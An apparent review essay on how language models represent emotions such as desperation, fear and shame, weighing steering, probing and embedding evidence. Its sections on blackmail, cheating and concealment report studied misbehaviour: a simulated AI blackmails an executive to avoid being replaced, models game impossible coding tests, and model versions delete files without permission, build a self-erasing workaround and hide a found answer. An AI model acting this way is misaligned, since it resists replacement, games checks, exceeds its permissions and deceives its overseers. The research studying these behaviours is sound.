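The model can still recover the earlier emotion. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a statement that refers to both people. When a word like "her" referred back to the calm person, the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. If Marta's story turned to the weather for a paragraph and then came back to Marta, we would expect the vector for her anger to fade and then become active again at her name.

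The researchers also looked for a direction that would show a character's emotion at every token, whether or not it was relevant at that moment. They generated dialogues with a preamble about how a character feels, and varied what the character then does. A logistic probe learned to identify the emotion from the activations during the character's turns. With 15 emotions to choose from, guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time. On dialogues held out from training, the probe did far better:

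| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story in which the characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses another person's feelings | 82.6% |

The probe's good scores on held-out dialogues are weak evidence of a lasting internal state, even though it often works when the character never shows the emotion. The same probe failed on natural text, where its readings were also very low. The held-out dialogues came from the same process as the training dialogues, so they would have had the same quirks, and good scores on them could not reveal the probe's overfitting.

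A lasting state might still exist in a form that a linear probe can't read. The researchers also suggest that the model may not need a lasting state, because attention can retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens. An attention head scores each earlier token using a list of numbers called its key, and copies information from a second list called its value. Both lists remain available while the model continues the text. The information that Marta is furious can therefore go unused at the tokens about the tin until the model retrieves it at a later token. An assistant that seems to stay in one mood through a conversation may be reactivating the same emotion concept at each step.

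An engram is also dormant between acts of recall, so this weakens the comparison with engrams less than it seems to. But the model has two kinds of dormant information. Its general knowledge of anger is in the weights, while the fact that Marta is angry is in the keys and values for this text and disappears with it.

### Concealed emotions

While searching for a lasting state, the researchers found separate directions for emotions that a situation implies but a character doesn't show. They generated 100 dialogues for each of 210 pairs of a real and a displayed emotion, then computed a vector for each real emotion. The "anger deflection" vector activates when people say they aren't angry in circumstances where they might well be. It has very low cosine similarity with the ordinary anger vector. After the researchers removed the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variance among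 the ordinary emotion vectors, about 80 per cent of each deflection vector's length remained.

The steering results suggested the same thing. In one scenario, David owes $30,000 to someone who has threatened to kill him. Without steering, he admits he is afraid. With the fear deflection vector added, he replies, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." Subtracting the ordinary fear vector makes him sound more positive instead.

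So the model doesn't seem to represent hidden anger as a weaker form of open anger. If the same is true of shame, which people often conceal, a vector extracted from stories where characters visibly blush and avert their eyes might miss much of the shame in ordinary conversation.

### The speaker and the other person

To see how the model keeps two speakers' emotions apart, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each speaker a random emotion. They computed separate vectors for the human's and the assistant's emotions from the human's turns, then did the same with the assistant's turns.

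The model appears to use two sets of emotion vectors, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other party. The vector for the human's anger during the human's turns was very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns. The two vectors for the non-speaker's anger were also similar to each other. But the vectors for the speaker's anger and the non-speaker's anger were nearly orthogonal, meaning their cosine similarity was close to zero. The 171 emotions were arranged in much the same way in both sets.

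Neither copy is specific to the assistant. When the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two generically named people, they found almost the same directions. This is good evidence that the model reuses the same structure for any pair of speakers.

The directions for the other speaker's emotions also seem to include the present speaker's reaction. When the researchers steered the model with the direction for the other speaker's fear, it answered a simple greeting with reassurance ("You're safe"). The direction for the other speaker's anger produced an apology, and it is most similar to the directions for the present speaker's "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.355) and "guilty" (0.338). More generally, high arousal in one speaker goes with lower arousal in the other (r = −0.47), as if one person were calming the other down, while valence shows no such relationship (r = 0.07). Claude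 wrote the dialogues, so some of these pairings may reflect how it tends to write conversations.

The model has at least three directions that someone could reasonably call "anger": one for the speaker's anger, one for the other person's, and one for anger that nobody expresses. It may also have separate directions for betrayal, since betrayal looks very different to the person who commits it and the person who suffers it, but the study didn't test this.

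### Preferences under steering

Steering the model towards an emotion makes it more likely to complete "He feels" with the matching word. A useful control is to ask the steered model "What just happened?" If the vectors contained plots from the stories, the model might describe a lost inheritance or a cancelled party. Instead, it kept answering that it had no context, sometimes in a tone that fitted the emotion.

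To measure the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, had the model choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

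Next they split the activities into two halves and steered only on the tokens describing activities in one half. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that leads its rival by D points is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An option with a 212-point lead would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time, and one with a 303-point deficit about 15 per cent. The average shifts would therefore turn an even choice into a fairly predictable one. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering with a vector was closely related to that vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

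This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that each emotion has its own effect on preferences. An emotion's pleasantness largely predicts how its vector relates to preference (r = 0.76), so a general distinction between good and bad could explain much of the pattern.

The preference experiment also used strong steering, at half the typical length of an activation (strength 0.5). When the researchers steered the model with "blissful" at strength 0.3 and asked it to describe the fraud against elderly people, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its answer no longer mentioned the fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from the model misreading the option rather than evaluating it differently.

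### Blackmail and cheating

The blackmail experiment used much weaker steering. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email for a fictional company. The emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace Alex, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version never blackmailed anyone in this scenario, as it showed too much awareness of being tested.

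| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

These rates come from one scenario. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so how pleasant an emotion is can't explain the results. Steering towards anger increased blackmail most at about half the strength used in the table. At twice the strength in the table, Alex told the whole company about the affair, which left nothing to threaten Kyle with. Reducing nervousness made blackmail more common and removed most of the moral hesitation from Alex's reasoning.

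The effect also appeared in seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. As steering with "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. The same change in steering with "calm" lowered it from about 65 to about 10 per cent. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It detected that the test lists were evenly spaced, and wrote code that checked a few entries and then applied a formula. It cheated in this way 30 per cent of the time without steering, 100 per cent at strength 0.05 towards "desperate", and 0 per cent at the same strength in the opposite direction.

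The vectors clearly pass the addition test. The evidence for removal is weaker because subtracting a vector, unlike ablating it, continues past zero and pushes the activations towards the opposite. If "calm" lies roughly opposite "desperate", subtracting "desperate" may add calm, just as subtracting betrayal in the two-number example could produce trust. The zero blackmail rate in the table therefore doesn't show that blackmail depends on the "desperate" vector.

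*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* objects that an emotion in animals reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, while the study shows only that the vectors modulate output. This is a reasonable objection to the term "functional emotions", which the researchers use for behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by emotion concepts. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the model represents those concepts.

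### Emotions or situations?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) accepts that the vectors influence behaviour but questions what they represent. One hypothesis is that the model has something like desperation, which drives its actions. The other is that the model represents kinds of situation, distinguished by how severe the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, and how easily an action could be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so directions extracted from emotional stories would partly align with the model's representations of them. The "desperate" vector would then be a projection of something like "an agent running out of options".

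The stories used for extraction make this plausible. In one example for "desperate", David's rent cheque has bounced, his phone is cut off, and a pawn shop is his last option. Subtracting the grand mean removes the topics but not the shortage of options, because desperate characters lack options much more often than calm ones.

Steering can't easily separate the hypotheses either. Let s be a direction of length one for running out of options, and let c be its cosine similarity with the "desperate" vector v. Adding αv to an activation h moves it along s by

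(h + αv) · s − h · s = α |v| c

If c were 0.6, steering with the emotion would produce 60 per cent as much movement along s as steering directly with the situation. Blackmail could rise in both cases.

Most of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company offered only to selected partners. Researchers examined coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before that action and let an earlier version of the model continue. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects, as did steering with vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". In sessions without steering, positive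 emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

It's odd that relaxation makes Mythos Preview more destructive, since calm prevented blackmail in Sonnet. Anthropic suspects that negative emotions make the model stop and think, much as they make people ruminate. Peiris points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a trait, and proposes that both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. That is possible, but they could also make the model careful for different reasons, just as a suspicious person and a meticulous person may both read a contract twice.

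Peiris also discusses a session in which the model tried to prove an inequality that has no proof. The "desperate" vector rose as attempts failed, fell when the model settled for a trivial case with the variables set to zero, and rose again when the model doubted this would work. By the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" were rising as the model confidently presented a final proof, which was wrong. Peiris considers this satisfaction anomalous if the vectors represent emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right. Emotions depend on how things seem, so this episode fits both hypotheses.

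The next piece of evidence comes from Sonnet. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating even when the model's text remained composed, whereas steering away from "calm" also increased cheating but produced outbursts in capital letters. Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, more of it should look more desperate. In the blackmail scenario it did: the reasoning became frantic, and Alex described the threat as its only chance to survive. So the composure is a feature of the programming tasks rather than of the vector. (Peiris later writes that steering with desperation changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour, which is the reverse of what Sofroniew and colleagues observed in those tasks.)

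Two of the Sonnet results bear more directly on the dispute. In the overdose prompt, the user is cheerful but the situation is dangerous, and the "terrified" vector tracks the danger. When users insult the assistant and it answers calmly, the ordinary anger vector stays low, matching the calm expression even though the situation would normally provoke anger. Defenders of the situational hypothesis could reply that an assistant being insulted is also a kind of situation, and that it usually leads to a calm answer. Peiris objects that the functional-emotions hypothesis is hard to falsify if each kind of misbehaviour can have its own emotion, but the situational hypothesis has the same weakness if each kind can have its own situation.

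The answer matters less for engrams. Danger and betrayal are themselves situations, so a reusable structure for "someone I relied on has turned against me" would be a good candidate for an engram of betrayal even if nothing about it were emotional. The objection is stronger for shame, because a vector for shame might instead represent being caught.

### The test that Peiris proposes

Anthropic's researchers found two sessions in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. In one, the model found a way to edit files it didn't have permission to edit, and designed the workaround to erase itself afterwards. In the other, the model had instructions not to look for the answer to its task, but came across it by accident. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion.

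Anthropic analysed these sessions with SAE features and an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes activations in words. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the cover-up. In the first session, the verbaliser described mounting excitement while the model was building the workaround, and then "cleanup to avoid detection". The analysis includes no readings from the emotion vectors.

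Peiris proposes taking those readings. If the emotion vectors stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the structure that matters for this behaviour lies outside the emotion vectors. If they show a recognisable pattern that matches the features, the emotional interpretation gains support. She also expects functional emotions to persist through both phases of the first session, and situational projections to fade once the cover-up begins. This second prediction is less decisive than the first, because the vectors in Sonnet change from one phrase to the next and could well fade during the cover-up even if they represent emotions. Flat readings also would not show whether the "desperate" vector represents desperation in other settings.

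A second test uses only the vectors. Anthropic compared the emotion vectors with a feature that responds to unsafe and risky code, and found that the most similar were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. That is probably well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it means that less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length lies along any one of these vectors (0.13² ≈ 0.017). Peiris suggests computing the same similarities for the concealment features.

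Finally, she proposes running the SAE on the sessions in which desperation rose before the model cheated. If features for cheating activate before or while the "desperate" vector rises, desperation is unlikely to have started the cheating in those sessions, even though steering with that vector can make cheating more common.

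## Is it more than a dictionary of word meanings?

A sceptic could accept the map of 171 emotions but attribute it to vocabulary. Words that people use in similar ways have similar static embeddings, as "afraid" and "scared" do in Gemma. Averaging such embeddings over emotional stories might alone produce an orderly map. In that case, the map would show that the model has learned word meanings, but not that it has formed an engram.

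This would also explain why the map resembles the one psychologists draw. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues found that evaluation and activity, which roughly match valence and arousal, are leading dimensions in how people judge word meanings. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), which found a similar map in five models, notes that the map might reflect how English encodes feeling.

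### What the words of the stories contain

In September 2026, Hollowell used the static embeddings of Gemma 2 27B to measure how much this explanation accounts for. He looked up the words in the 205,200 stories rather than the 171 emotion words. None of the 300 stories he checked named its emotion.

Let p_c(w) be the average share of a story about emotion c that consists of the token w, let p(w) be the mean of these shares over all the emotions, and let e(w) be the token's static embedding. The direction for c is then

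v_c = Σ_w [p_c(w) − p(w)] e(w)

It depends only on which tokens the stories about c use more or less than other stories do, and on the dictionary entries for those tokens. Word order drops out. Consider two versions of Marta's story:

- Marta trusted her brother and feared her neighbour. Her brother robbed her.
- Marta trusted her neighbour and feared her brother. Her brother robbed her.

Both contain the same words, so their average embeddings are identical, but only the first is clearly a betrayal.

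Even without word order, the embeddings reproduce much of the map that Hollowell found at layer 31 of 46:

| Measure | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component's correlation with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component's correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Similarity of the whole map to the one at layer 31 (RSA) | 0.88 | 1 |

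The last row compares the cosine similarities between emotions in the embeddings with those at layer 31. The first 22 layers hardly improve on the embeddings, averaging 0.89 and then 0.90. The score rises to 0.98 over the next five layers and reaches 0.999 in layers 27 to 34.

Squaring the score of 0.88 gives about 0.78, so roughly a fifth of the variation in similarity between emotions at layer 31 can't be predicted from the embeddings. In the first twelve layers, where the score is almost the same, only about seven of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours are also among its ten nearest at layer 31. Such local detail matters for an engram of shame, which should be closer to guilt than to sadness in general.

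Some of the map can be reproduced without knowing what any word means. A month later, Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, split the 100 story topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion in one half to the same emotion in the other. Word counts alone, without a language model, were enough to match about 88 per cent of the 171 emotions. Removing the names of the emotions made no difference. Claude wrote the stories and evidently uses a recognisable vocabulary for each emotion, so some of the structure that researchers find in Gemma was already in the texts they gave it.

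The same study repeated the embedding baseline in six Gemma 2 models. Valence correlated with human ratings at 0.48 to 0.51 in all six, but the four smaller models reached this range only after cleaning, up from close to zero. So the embeddings contain valence information, but other properties of the tokens can hide it.

### Do the layers build arousal?

Arousal was nearly absent from the embeddings of all six models, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.18, none statistically significant. Hollowell concludes that the network must form its representation of arousal after the embedding layer.

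Hollowell still doesn't count arousal as replicated, even though its correlation at layer 31 almost equals the one in Claude. He required each dimension to stay in place when the layer or the number of emotions changes. Valence did, but arousal didn't in either case. Its correlation with the second component is −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stays positive only from layer 27 onwards. The arousal result also depends on a long list of emotions. When he recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.

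Given these failures, "build" may be too strong a word. A model can represent arousal even when no single principal component corresponds to it. At layer 26, the best combination of the second and third components correlates with arousal at 0.71, compared with 0.75 at layer 31, so most of the apparent jump between those layers comes from arousal moving onto a single component.

The 0.18 figure for the embeddings also describes only the second component. Hollowell cites earlier work in which Hollis and colleagues recovered human ratings of affect from static word embeddings, although arousal was not among the leading components. The layers clearly make arousal more prominent, but it is still unclear whether they create it.

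In the same part of the network, halfway through the model, the vectors also begin to point towards the names of their emotions, although they were extracted from stories that never name the emotion. Hollowell used each vector to score all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and noted the rank of the emotion's own word. The median rank was about 23,700 at layer 22 and about 5,400 at layer 23. Results from the smaller Gemma models weaken the evidence that these layers connect a situation to a word, because the median word in those models already ranks in the top few thousand after the first layer. Hollowell also notes that there was no control to test whether directions of every kind might become readable at this depth.

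### What activates the vectors in ordinary text

If the vectors were just dictionary entries, they should respond most strongly to the name of the emotion. Hollowell took the 20 documents that activated each vector most, 3,420 in all. Only 148 contained the emotion's name, and the strongest activation fell on the name in just 9 of those. Both figures are evidence against the idea that the vectors detect particular words. The first is more informative because it means a vector can respond strongly to a document that never names its emotion, although the document may still contain many related words, such as "pounding" and "trembling" for fear.

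The tokens that activate the vectors most strongly are also a problem for the view that the vectors represent concepts. About half are numerals, punctuation, spaces or function words. Numerals are the largest group, usually as part of a tag such as "NAME_1" that replaces a person's name in anonymised chat logs. Eight of ten vectors for joy peak on the same digit in the same document. For "desperate" and "surprised", most of the top passages had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both.

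These peaks could reflect computation in context. The digit in "NAME_1" has the same static embedding as it would in a phone number, so if the joy direction is active there because of the surrounding sentence, attention must have carried that information there. Hollowell cites Tigges and colleagues, who found that models partly summarise sentiment at punctuation marks and names. But random directions peak on such tokens even more often, so many of the peaks are probably side effects of unusually large activations. He suggests testing this by ablating the emotion directions at these tokens only and checking whether the readings elsewhere change.

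The vectors also overlap more in natural text than their names suggest. The 20 strongest passages for each of 16 fear vectors total 320, but they have only 72 distinct peaks among them. "Frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell describes the group as "a single racing-heart detector". This is better evidence for a general representation of fear than for 16 separate ones.

He found that vectors with similar directions also tend to be active at the same tokens. Across 831,703 tokens, the similarity of two vectors and the correlation between their activity agreed at r = 0.907. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because algebra guarantees some of it. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, two vectors u and v have activity that correlates at

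r(u, v) = uᵀCv / √(uᵀCu · vᵀCv)

If activations varied equally in all directions, this would equal the cosine similarity of u and v, whatever the text was about. Real activations vary more in some directions than others, so the result could have been lower. A useful baseline would be the same 171 vectors after a random rotation, which keeps their similarities to each other but removes their connection with emotion.

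Finally, Hollowell compared each vector's activity on its own stories with its activity on ordinary text. The median gap was 2.08 standard deviations. "Hurt", the nearest entry to "betrayed" on the list, had one of the smallest gaps, less than 1.2. Hollowell attributes such small gaps to general expressions of distress being common in ordinary text.

### From a description to a word

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested whether language models can, like people, recognise a concept from a description that doesn't name it. They gave Llama 3 70B a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", followed by an arrow, and checked whether it continued with the right word. For everyday objects, it was right 79.5 per cent of the time after one worked example and 89.5 per cent after 24. On a broader set of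 21,402 concepts that also included verbs, adjectives and adverbs, it was right 71.6 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that abstract or complex concepts, which would include trust and betrayal, may be harder.

When they shuffled all the words in the descriptions of objects, accuracy fell only to 77.5 per cent, so word order matters, but much less than the words themselves. This is unsurprising for the moon, since "Earth", "natural" and "satellite" suggest it in any order. Relying so little on word order would be a more serious limitation for betrayal, as the two versions of Marta's story show.

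Xu and colleagues also recorded the activation at the arrow, in the second-to-last layer. The arrow has the same static embedding in every prompt, so anything the activation contains about the moon must come from the description. With one worked example, the similarities between concepts correlated at 0.80 with those obtained from 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97, and which examples the prompt contained made little difference.

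At that point the model is about to write its answer, so the activation may represent the word "moon" as much as the concept. But a comparison with human judgements suggests that the activation is at least more than a static entry for the word. FastText, a widely used set of static embeddings, predicted human ratings of how related two words are about as well as Llama did (0.753 for FastText and 0.755 for Llama). It was much worse at predicting ratings of how similar two words are in meaning (0.464 and 0.771).

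This difference is important for trust and betrayal. The two words are closely related, because people often write about them together, but they mean nearly opposite things. A dictionary built from the company that words keep could easily confuse relatedness with similarity. (FastText isn't Llama's own embedding table, so this comparison is less controlled than Hollowell's.)

Xu and colleagues caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate text normally.

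### Copying words and copying meanings

There is more direct evidence that models process meanings separately from words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied the attention heads that models use to repeat something from earlier in a text. Their idea came from research on reading. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". The patient apparently still understood the words but could not read their letters.

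To find heads that copy whole words, the researchers used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They put the word at the end of a string of random tokens and then began to repeat the string. Just before the word was due to repeat, when the next token should be "w", they measured how much each head raised the probability of "ax", the token after that. A head that raises it this early is probably copying the whole word. They also found heads that copy only the next token, and few heads were in both groups.

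Ablating each group in Llama 2 7B had a different effect:

| Task | Without the heads that copy meanings | Without the heads that copy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Translating words, giving synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Largely intact |
| Copying nonsense | Intact | Fails |
| Copying English words | Intact | Intact |

When the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead. For example, "in many cases have caught myself" became "I have caught myself many times". In another experiment, they took the outputs of the meaning-copying heads while the model translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

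Information about a word's meaning and its form can also be separated within a single activation. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether activations support calculations such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest match was right 47 per cent of the time with the raw activations, and 80 per cent of the time after the researchers transformed them with the weights of the meaning-copying heads. The weights of the token-copying heads instead brought out word form, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

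A static embedding belongs to a token rather than a word, so the model has no entry for "waxwing" and its layers must assemble the meaning. The simplest version of the deflationary view does not account for this, but a more sophisticated version could still be right. The meaning-copying heads handle individual words and names, so they could be moving entries from a dictionary organised by meaning instead of spelling. An engram for betrayal should also become active in Marta's story, where no single word has that meaning.

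### Fine distinctions and the good–bad divide

Two papers from November 2026 examine how much the models distinguish beyond good and bad. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) tested seven models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters on 36,308 Reddit comments. People had labelled each comment with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. When the researchers grouped the activations without using the labels, the activations in every model divided most clearly into two groups, which largely separated positive from negative comments, a distinction the embeddings already contain.

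Linear probes still found finer information, recovering the 28 labels with an average score of 0.36 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. Embarrassment and remorse were one of the seven pairs, out of 378, that most often fell into the same groups in every model, so shame may be hard to separate from similar emotions. Some of this overlap may come from the labels, since people also disagree about which comments express, for example, nervousness.

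Iyer and colleagues' comparison of methods is more relevant to the dictionary question. In Llama 3.2 1B, they measured how well the groups matched the 28 labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.171 when they used the activation at the end of the prompt, but only 0.045 when they averaged over the tokens of the comment. The prompt always ends the same way, so the static embedding at that position is identical for every comment, and the layers must have added all the information about the comment's emotion. That information could be just a blend of word meanings, but the gap suggests that averaging over tokens, as Hollowell and Sofroniew and colleagues did, may understate what a model computes from context.

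*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment* tested whether emotion directions help two small Qwen models judge whether a text is positive or negative. A classifier that used only the scores on eight emotion directions correctly classified 88.7 per cent of tweets in the smaller model and 90.7 per cent in the larger. A classifier that used the complete activations did only slightly better, at 91.7 and 93.5 per cent. But a good list of pleasant and unpleasant words might also do well at this task.

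Removing the emotion directions lowered the models' accuracy on tweets by 9 to 10 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for random directions. The comparison was unfair because the emotion directions contained a much larger part of the activation. After the researchers matched the size of the changes, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones. On film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The emotion directions also covered 41 to 67 per cent of the direction for sentiment, so even the effect on tweets may have little to do with particular emotions.

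### What a dictionary can and can't explain

The best evidence that these representations are more than a dictionary comes from cases where the word meanings stay the same but the right interpretation changes, as in the negation tests on Claude. Betrayal should suit such tests because it depends on who relied on whom. If a betrayal direction is more active for the first story about Marta than for the second, averaging word meanings can't explain the difference.

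| Property | Is a dictionary enough? |
|---|---|
| Similar emotions lie close together | Mostly, though the layers refine the details |
| Emotions are arranged by valence | Partly, and the layers strengthen the pattern |
| Arousal is a leading dimension | No, but the embeddings may contain it in a less prominent form |
| A vector responds to text that never names its emotion | Possibly, if the text contains enough related words |
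| The model names an object from its description | Not entirely, since word order has some effect |
| Words made of several tokens have meanings of their own | No, because the model has no static embedding for the whole word |
| The response changes with negation, with a dangerous dose, or with who did what to whom | No, it needs computation in context |

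## What is known about trust, danger, shame and betrayal themselves?

Most of the evidence so far concerns emotions, but of the four concepts only shame, a feeling about oneself, is plainly an emotion. Danger is a judgement about a situation, trust is an attitude of one party towards another, and betrayal is something a person does to someone who relied on them. A single direction could mark a situation as dangerous, but it couldn't represent who trusted whom.

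### Danger

Danger and fear often go together, but either can occur alone. Someone asleep next to a leaking gas heater is in danger but feels no fear, while a passenger on a roller coaster may be terrified but safe. Psychologists who study appraisal, the way people evaluate what is happening to them, treat fear as a response to the judgement that something threatens them. A representation of danger should be active for the gas heater and only weakly active for the roller coaster.

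The overdose prompt resembles the gas heater, because the user is cheerful and the "terrified" vector responds to the dose. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar case among transcripts of Claude being tested. A user writes technical nonsense, such as a request to "sort the data by temporal coefficients", and the "afraid" vector becomes active while Claude considers whether the user might be confused or unwell. The researchers picked this example from the transcripts where the vector was most active, so it is an illustration rather than a measurement. However, "afraid" belongs to a cluster of 41 emotions that also includes "amazed", "puzzled" and "embarrassed", so these emotions may share intensity more than danger.

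The best causal evidence on fear comes from Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*. They collected 9,870 short texts whose writers had reported their own emotion, and had seven Gemma and Llama models complete the phrase "the emotion implied is" with one of six words. They then set individual SAE features to zero at the last token and recorded how much the score of each emotion word changed. If w_e is the change for emotion e, that emotion's share of the feature's total effect is

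p_e = |w_e| / Σ |w_e′|

where the sum runs over all six emotions. A feature that affects only "fear" has a share of 1 for fear and 0 for the rest, whereas a feature that affects all six equally has a share of 1/6 for each. The researchers kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions.

Fear had the most compact representation. On average, it involved about 34 features per model, each of which changed the score for "fear" by about 1.04. Disgust involved about 72 features with an average effect of 0.28. Ablating the fear features changed the model's answer more often than ablating those for any other emotion. The fear features were also the most likely to make the model answer with their own emotion when copied into a text about a different one.

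Fear therefore passes both a removal test and an addition test on this task. But the effects are largest in late layers, at the token where the model is about to name the emotion, so some of these features may represent the answer "fear" more than the content of the text. The texts describe what the writer felt, so results on them can't show how the model would handle the sleeper and the gas heater.

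Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tried something closer to the experiments on mice. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, processed three scenes in an abandoned warehouse district, where the character is robbed, bitten by a dog and falls through a rotten floor. It also processed three pleasant scenes in a market. For each scene, a program stored one pattern of features for the setting and another for the emotion. When a new scene resembled a stored setting, the program added the stored emotion pattern to the model's activations. A different model then rated how threatening the continuation was, from 1 to 10. For moderately similar scenes, such as a quiet street after dark, the average ratings were:

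| What the model received | Threat rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.45 |
| The stored emotion pattern | 4.88 |
| A written note about the earlier events | 6.60 |
| Both | 7.33 |

Adding an activation pattern from a frightening text can apparently make a model describe an unrelated street as more menacing, though a few plain sentences do this better. None of the four conditions adds a random vector of the same size, so some of the increase in menace could come from disturbing the model rather than from what the pattern represents. The memory is stored in a file that the researcher built, so the experiment imitates an engram (a memory trace) without showing that the model's weights contain one.

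Safety researchers study danger differently, by testing whether a model detects that a request would cause harm. *HARC* (2026) found that the direction for harmful requests and the direction for refusing them diverge in certain layers, so whether a model refuses a request does not reliably show whether it detected the harm. The two directions differed most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and a similar structure appeared in five model families. *DANGERLENS* (2026) examines whether models that give equally safe answers differ in which hazardous concepts are accessible inside them.

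*Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes measuring a model's recognition of danger separately from its behaviour. The score is based on the model's internal state after the model has processed the whole prompt and before it starts to reply. A score well above 0.5 means dangerous prompts produce more internal evidence of danger than harmless ones. Researchers can compare this score with an independent rating of how harmful the replies are.

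Harmfulness still doesn't match danger exactly, since it covers helping someone write a libel, which is hardly dangerous, and leaves out an avalanche, which involves no request. The vignettes in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) are closer to the everyday concept of danger. Some describe threats to people's safety or possessions, others describe threats to their values or identity, and each kind has its own non-threatening controls. The study used 120 vignettes of each kind to extract directions and another 300 to check them. Researchers can use this design to test whether a model treats a flood and an insult to the flag as the same kind of threat.

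It is unclear whether the fear features, the harmfulness direction and the threat directions reflect one structure or several. Part of this would be easy to test. Shu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of the two main models in *HARC*, so researchers could measure how closely its fear features align with its harmfulness direction, then test both on the sleeper and roller coaster cases.

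### Shame

Psychologists usually distinguish guilt about an act ("I did a terrible thing") from shame about the whole self ("I am a terrible person"), often as other people see it or would see it. Guilt tends to lead to apology and repair, while shame makes people want to hide. People can feel ashamed even when they are alone, contrary to an older view that shame is public and guilt private. Suppose Marta's brother regrets taking the money. Returning it with a letter looks like guilt, while moving to another town so that nobody who knows about it can look at him looks more like shame.

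The published lists of emotion vectors don't clearly show this distinction. In Claude, "ashamed", "guilty", "humiliated", "remorseful" and "self-critical" share a cluster, while "embarrassed", "mortified" and "self-conscious" are in the large cluster with fear. An audience can't explain the split, because humiliation needs one at least as much as embarrassment does. A more likely explanation is that embarrassment and mortification are sudden and intense, whereas shame and remorse last. But the method forces every emotion into one of ten clusters, so two emotions sharing a cluster is weak evidence that the model doesn't distinguish them.

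The steering results also mix guilt and shame. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "guilty" vector and had the model complete "He feels", it wrote that he feels "ashamed and guilty" and calls himself "a horrible person" who can't be forgiven. By the psychologists' definition, calling oneself a horrible person is shame. This is only one completion, at a high steering strength, but the stories used to make the vector make such a mixture likely. In one, David falsified paperwork after an accident, and his hand shakes because an honest new colleague will eventually review the files. He has harmed someone and also dreads being found out. Averaging over many stories like this would give a direction that covers both guilt and shame.

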